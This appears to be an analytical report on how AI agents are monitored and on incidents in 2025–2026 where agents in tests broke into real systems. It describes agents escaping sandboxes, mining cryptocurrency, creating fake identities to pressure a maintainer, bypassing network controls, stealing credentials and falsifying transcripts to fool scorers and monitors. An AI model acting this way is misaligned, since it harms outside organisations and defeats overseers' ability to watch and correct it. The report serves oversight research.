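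Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test agents against prompt injection. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex ran without restrictions and 5.83% with Auto-review. With the classifier on, none of the 720 attacks on each of three Claude models succeeded, but only 0.09% had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off. The Claude result is weak evidence of the classifier's effect, because the models themselves resisted nearly all attacks. Anthropic notes that OpenAI updated Auto-review after the test.

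A stress test of Claude Code's auto mode, summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, produced much worse figures. Its 128 scenarios were built around routine jobs, such as cleaning up branches and restarting services, and varied in how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones (20%).

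Going by the summary's figures, 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier, presumably because they were edits inside the project or other actions that auto mode allows unchecked. A better classifier could not have caught these. The classifier also missed 64 of the 91 unacceptable actions that did reach it. The scenarios were artificial, and a Claude model did most of the judging, with some human verification, so the 81% miss rate isn't an estimate for ordinary work. But the result shows that the classifier's published error rates don't describe the whole product, because they leave out actions that never reach it.

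### What ordinary deployers do

Information about ordinary users comes mainly from vendors and covers permissions more than logs. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. OpenAI found similarly broad rules among a sizeable minority of its own staff.

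Anthropic published its figures to justify making the classifier the default, so it had a reason to choose striking ones. But the figures count actual settings, so they are better evidence than a survey of what customers say they do. In auto mode, Anthropic disables rules broad enough to let an agent run any code, because the commands they allow would otherwise never reach the classifier.

Deployers of Codex can keep fairly complete records. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the software can export users' requests, approval decisions, the results of tool calls, and the connections that its network filter allowed or blocked. OpenAI's security team uses these logs together with ordinary endpoint detection. When the endpoint product reports that Codex did something unusual, an AI system reads the Codex logs to find out what the user had asked for and who approved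 the action, then passes its analysis to the security team. The host sensor detects the event and the agent's log helps explain it, much as AgentSight's developers proposed, but OpenAI doesn't report how often the combination catches real problems. The availability of log export also doesn't show how many customers turn it on or read the logs.

Keeping logs will become a legal duty for some systems. The EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that they record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and deployers must also monitor how the system operates. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those that form part of products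 already under EU safety rules. An ordinary coding agent would probably not count as high-risk. For most high-risk systems, the Act states the purpose of the logs but does not list the events they must contain, so it is unclear whether a record of tool calls is enough or the machine's own records are also needed.

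## Incident reports: which monitor raised the alarm

In four well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, agents attacked or misused computer systems unrelated to their tasks. The organisations running them had logged the agents' actions, and those logs were very useful for explaining the incidents afterwards. But the logs seldom raised the alarm, mostly because nobody was reading them at the time.

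### A firewall alert during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, an agent model for programming and similar work. During training, ROME called tools and ran code on cloud servers, and the software kept a trace of each attempt.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an ordinary fault, such as a badly configured rule for outgoing traffic, or a break-in from outside, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The team compared the times of the alerts with the training traces and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code. According to the model's logs, the agent had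 started these actions itself, without being prompted to, and they weren't needed for its tasks.

In one episode, the agent opened a connection from a server to an outside address, and that connection could have given someone remote access. Because the connection started from the inside, a firewall that filtered only incoming traffic would not have stopped it.

Neither record would have been enough alone. The firewall logged the traffic but nothing that would distinguish an agent from a human intruder. The traces contained the agent's commands, but ROME's training used more than a million traces, and the alert times narrowed down which ones to read.

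The paper doesn't give dates, the number of alerts, or the time the team took to identify the agent. It is good evidence about the order of discovery, but it doesn't show how much the firewall missed. An agent that misused the servers without sending unusual traffic would not have triggered a firewall alert.

### Tor traffic at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience in July 2026 but reported it in more detail. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a test in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools.

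On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, the staff running the test were reviewing the agent's activity. They found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where developers share code. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

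Over the following days, AISI used software to scan the transcripts of every run, and experts analysed them by hand. They found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most were part of one long effort by a single agent, which created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the change. The Tor alert had flagged one suspicious transfer, and the reviewers found the rest in the transcripts.

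An hour is fast, but it is measured from the alert. The agents behaved this way between 25 and 28 July, so up to three days passed before anyone at AISI noticed. AISI acknowledges that its general security monitoring picked up the traffic afterwards, and that monitoring designed to follow the test live could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

The alarm also depended partly on luck. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. If it had done the same things over an ordinary encrypted connection, the traffic would have looked much like the downloads AISI had permitted. The sensor detected an unusual route and had no access to the malicious code or the deception.

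The maintainer, who could read the code, rejected the change. After someone publicly challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. So at least one outsider was suspicious while the agent was still running, possibly before AISI's own alarm.

### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face attack

A network alarm helps only if somebody acts on it, which became a problem at OpenAI. In the summer of 2026 the company was using a test called ExploitGym to see whether its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or one another, but they could fetch software from an internal package store, and they found ways to use it to exchange messages and reach the internet. In July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

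METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

OpenAI had several warnings, which OpenAI lists in its technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What somebody noticed | What OpenAI did |
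|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team observed an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No response reported |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a common way of looking for machines to attack | Traced the activity to ExploitGym but let the run continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed the package store's collapse under the agents' activity, and staff found that agents had administrator access | Took the store offline and rebuilt it, then resumed the tests on 7 July |
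| 19 July | The security tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related requests from accounts linked to the store | Began stopping the tests the same day |

The June alert came about a day after agents gained administrator access to the store. Responders established that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into the network. The sensor and the first part of the investigation had worked, but the on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says the leaders handling incidents did not understand the significance of the message board at the time.

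Stopping that run might not have prevented the July attack. After the rebuild, agents reached the internet again in less than two days. On 9 July, OpenAI's outgoing network controls blocked one agent, but it then found a way around them through the package store. The reference monitor is meant to rule out this kind of bypass.

### Who connected the two sides

Agents began extracting information from Hugging Face's production systems early on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to software that uses a language model to pick out the real security alerts. Several alerts together revealed the break-in. The last recorded action came on the afternoon of 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access, so the agents had been inside for about two and a half days.

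Hugging Face published a fuller timeline two weeks later. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of its security produced signals during the attack, but nobody combined them or raised their priority in time. This seems to contradict the first account, though both could be true if the software connected the alerts late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting to reach a responder within minutes of a serious signal on any day of the week, so the weekend may also have mattered.

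When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. Neither did OpenAI, which contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

The alert that led OpenAI to the answer, on 19 July, was about agents in later runs attacking OpenAI's own systems rather than Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. By then, nine days had passed since the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems.

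After its final alert, OpenAI also took longer than AISI to stop the agents. By OpenAI's timeline, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from a credential store, including some for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these to interfere with the tool, but the episode shows why host sensors and their credentials need to be out of the monitored agent's reach.

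### What "missing visibility" meant

Commentators blamed the incident on poor visibility. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* concluded that companies can't see enough of what agents do. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, argued that if OpenAI had been fully unaware of what its agents were doing, this cast doubt on its ability to monitor them. But OpenAI later reported that some of its staff did know that agents were misusing the package store and treated it as a problem they could contain.

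Both companies had a lot of data. Hugging Face had thousands of weak signals spread over several systems, and the agents' many failed attempts made the successful ones hard to pick out. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, but its chain-of-thought monitoring mostly didn't cover research runs like these. OpenAI plans to add more sensors on its host machines, which should help detect activity that transcripts don't contain, but they would not have changed the decision of 27 June.

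The agents' logs did make it possible to reconstruct the attack. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face as saying it recovered about 17,600 actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. The company used AI to decode and sort them because doing this by hand was impractical. The agents had also disguised much of the data they took. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face recovered after working out the encoding. A monitor searching for known passwords or keys would presumably have had the same trouble.

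OpenAI and METR disagreed about the agents' motive, even though the transcripts included full reasoning. OpenAI concluded that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions to the test. METR thought they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review and left much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

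### Breaches that stayed in Anthropic's logs

Anthropic took longer to discover its incidents because no alarm prompted anyone to check its logs. It started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day.

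In each incident, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems during an exercise to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. Anthropic had stated in its prompts that there was no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside partner, had been connected to the internet by mistake. The earliest incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

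The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, and a small sample would probably have missed them. Each run included roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor that read the logs even an hour behind the agent could have interrupted most of them long before the end. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

An automated check did detect part of one incident. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. PyPI's security system removed the package after about an hour, which limited the damage but did not lead Anthropic to the agent.

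The first review also missed a case. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search for transcripts, and the search overlooked a group of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while preparing transcripts for an independent review by METR. The runs contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

Anthropic then searched much more widely, in two stages:

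1. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. It passed on 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million for harmful conduct.

The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is fairly reassuring about incidents that leave an outside address in the transcript. It is weaker evidence about cases like the earlier build script, because that transcript would contain no outside address and the first stage would discard it. Finding four incidents again is also a small test, particularly since Anthropic already knew about them.

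Bishop's 1989 distinction between logging and auditing fits this case. Anthropic had been logging transcripts all along but did not begin auditing them until July. It says that it and its partner could also have reviewed the network logs more thoroughly.

### First detectors and delays

The table starts each case at the first known misconduct. OpenAI has two rows because its agents compromised the company's own package store before they attacked Hugging Face.

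| Case | What led to the discovery | Delay | What the agents' logs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Firewall alert about outgoing traffic | Not published | The agent, not an intruder, had started the traffic |
| AISI | Network alert about Tor | Up to 3 days | 19 actions in 10 runs, and how they were connected |
| OpenAI, package store in June | Network alert about a port sweep | About 1 day | The agents' use of the store as a message board |
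| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | Alert about later activity in OpenAI's own systems | 9 days | The agents' reasoning and how they worked together |
| Hugging Face | Several security alerts combined | Up to 2.5 days | A timeline of about 17,600 actions |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Search of stored transcripts | About 3 months for the earliest | The whole discovery |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Second search of transcripts | About 7 months | The whole discovery |

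Alarms at the machine boundary first revealed the ROME and AISI incidents, which shows that an edge check can notice misbehaviour that starts inside an agent. No attacker had sent these agents hostile instructions, but the agents' own actions created traffic unusual enough to stand out. In both cases, staff then needed the agent's logs to find out what had happened.

OpenAI's June alert nearly fits the same pattern, but its internal team had already observed forbidden internet access in May. OpenAI doesn't explain how the team noticed. If the team noticed by reading transcripts, the first detection came from an agent's own log, and the response was still inadequate.

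AISI's delay was three days and Anthropic's was three months mostly because someone was watching AISI's sensor and nobody was watching Anthropic's transcripts. The delays therefore can't be used to rank the monitors. No case compares a network monitor with a log monitor while both are running.

The table also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. An agent that misbehaves over permitted connections will probably not set off a network alarm, and it will enter the record only if somebody searches the logs, as Anthropic did. The table may therefore make network alarms look more effective than they are. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically,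 which would make it easier to estimate what each kind of monitor misses.

Most of these accounts come from AI developers describing their own failures. METR examined the behaviour of OpenAI's agents but not OpenAI's investigation or response, so OpenAI is the only source for when it noticed problems. Developers and government testers also have security staff and keep unusually full records. A small firm that uses a coding agent may have no one to watch a firewall or interpret the agent's log. It might learn of a problem from an outsider, as victims of ordinary intrusions often do.

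### Transcripts that misled their readers

Reading the logs is not always enough, because the agent's output makes up a large part of them. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had researched how to falsify their transcripts. They wrongly believed that the test's scorer would read the transcripts and disqualify solutions obtained by cheating. One technique made the transcript show a different command from the one that ran. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it on a small scale.

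OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Intact logs may still mislead a monitor, since they can accurately record a command whose real effect the agent has disguised. A kernel sensor would have an advantage here because it records the program that actually runs. The chain of thought was also useful, because the agents wrote very openly in it about trying to deceive the scorer.

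The reasoning was much less helpful in Anthropic's most serious incident. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. In July, Anthropic largely accepted these statements as sincere and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it withdrew that judgement and wrote that it should not have based such strong claims about the model's beliefs on the model's own statements.

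Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed fresh copies of the model the results of individual tool calls, without the earlier reasoning, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

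The same reasoning misled new monitors that Anthropic tested, which read stored transcripts, including the chain of thought, for sabotage and extreme recklessness. They caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated and the actions as harming nobody. This is a real case of the problem that led Anthropic to withhold the agent's prose from its Claude Code classifier. A monitor that received only the actions and tool results might have done better, though Anthropic's experiment with fresh copies tested the agent model, not a monitor.

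### The filters that were switched off

AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI had all disabled the filters that normally stop their models from helping with cyberattacks, because they wanted to measure what the models could do. These incidents therefore aren't evidence that such filters fail. The companies have instead tried their safeguards on the recorded runs, or estimated what the safeguards would have done.

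| Safeguard | Result on the recorded incidents |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's filters against cyberattacks | Would have blocked all three of the first incidents |
| Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code's auto mode | Would have blocked two of the three |
| Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
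| OpenAI's current chain-of-thought monitoring | Would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because a filter against cyberattacks would probably also have blocked the authorised exercise, which was itself a cyberattack on a fictional target. OpenAI similarly found that its filters would have flagged the models' ordinary work on ExploitGym as unsafe. Blocking everything would have prevented the incidents but made the tests impossible. The results for auto mode and Auto-review are more informative because those checks judge particular actions.

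OpenAI's claim about its chain-of-thought monitoring is plausible because the agents wrote openly about the message board, and one wrote "OH MY GOD!" on discovering it. But OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate. Anthropic's failure with Mythos 5 shows that a similar monitor can read the whole record and still reach the wrong conclusion.

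Filters also hindered the defence. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, they had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, since both might send the same text. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Running it on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company again.
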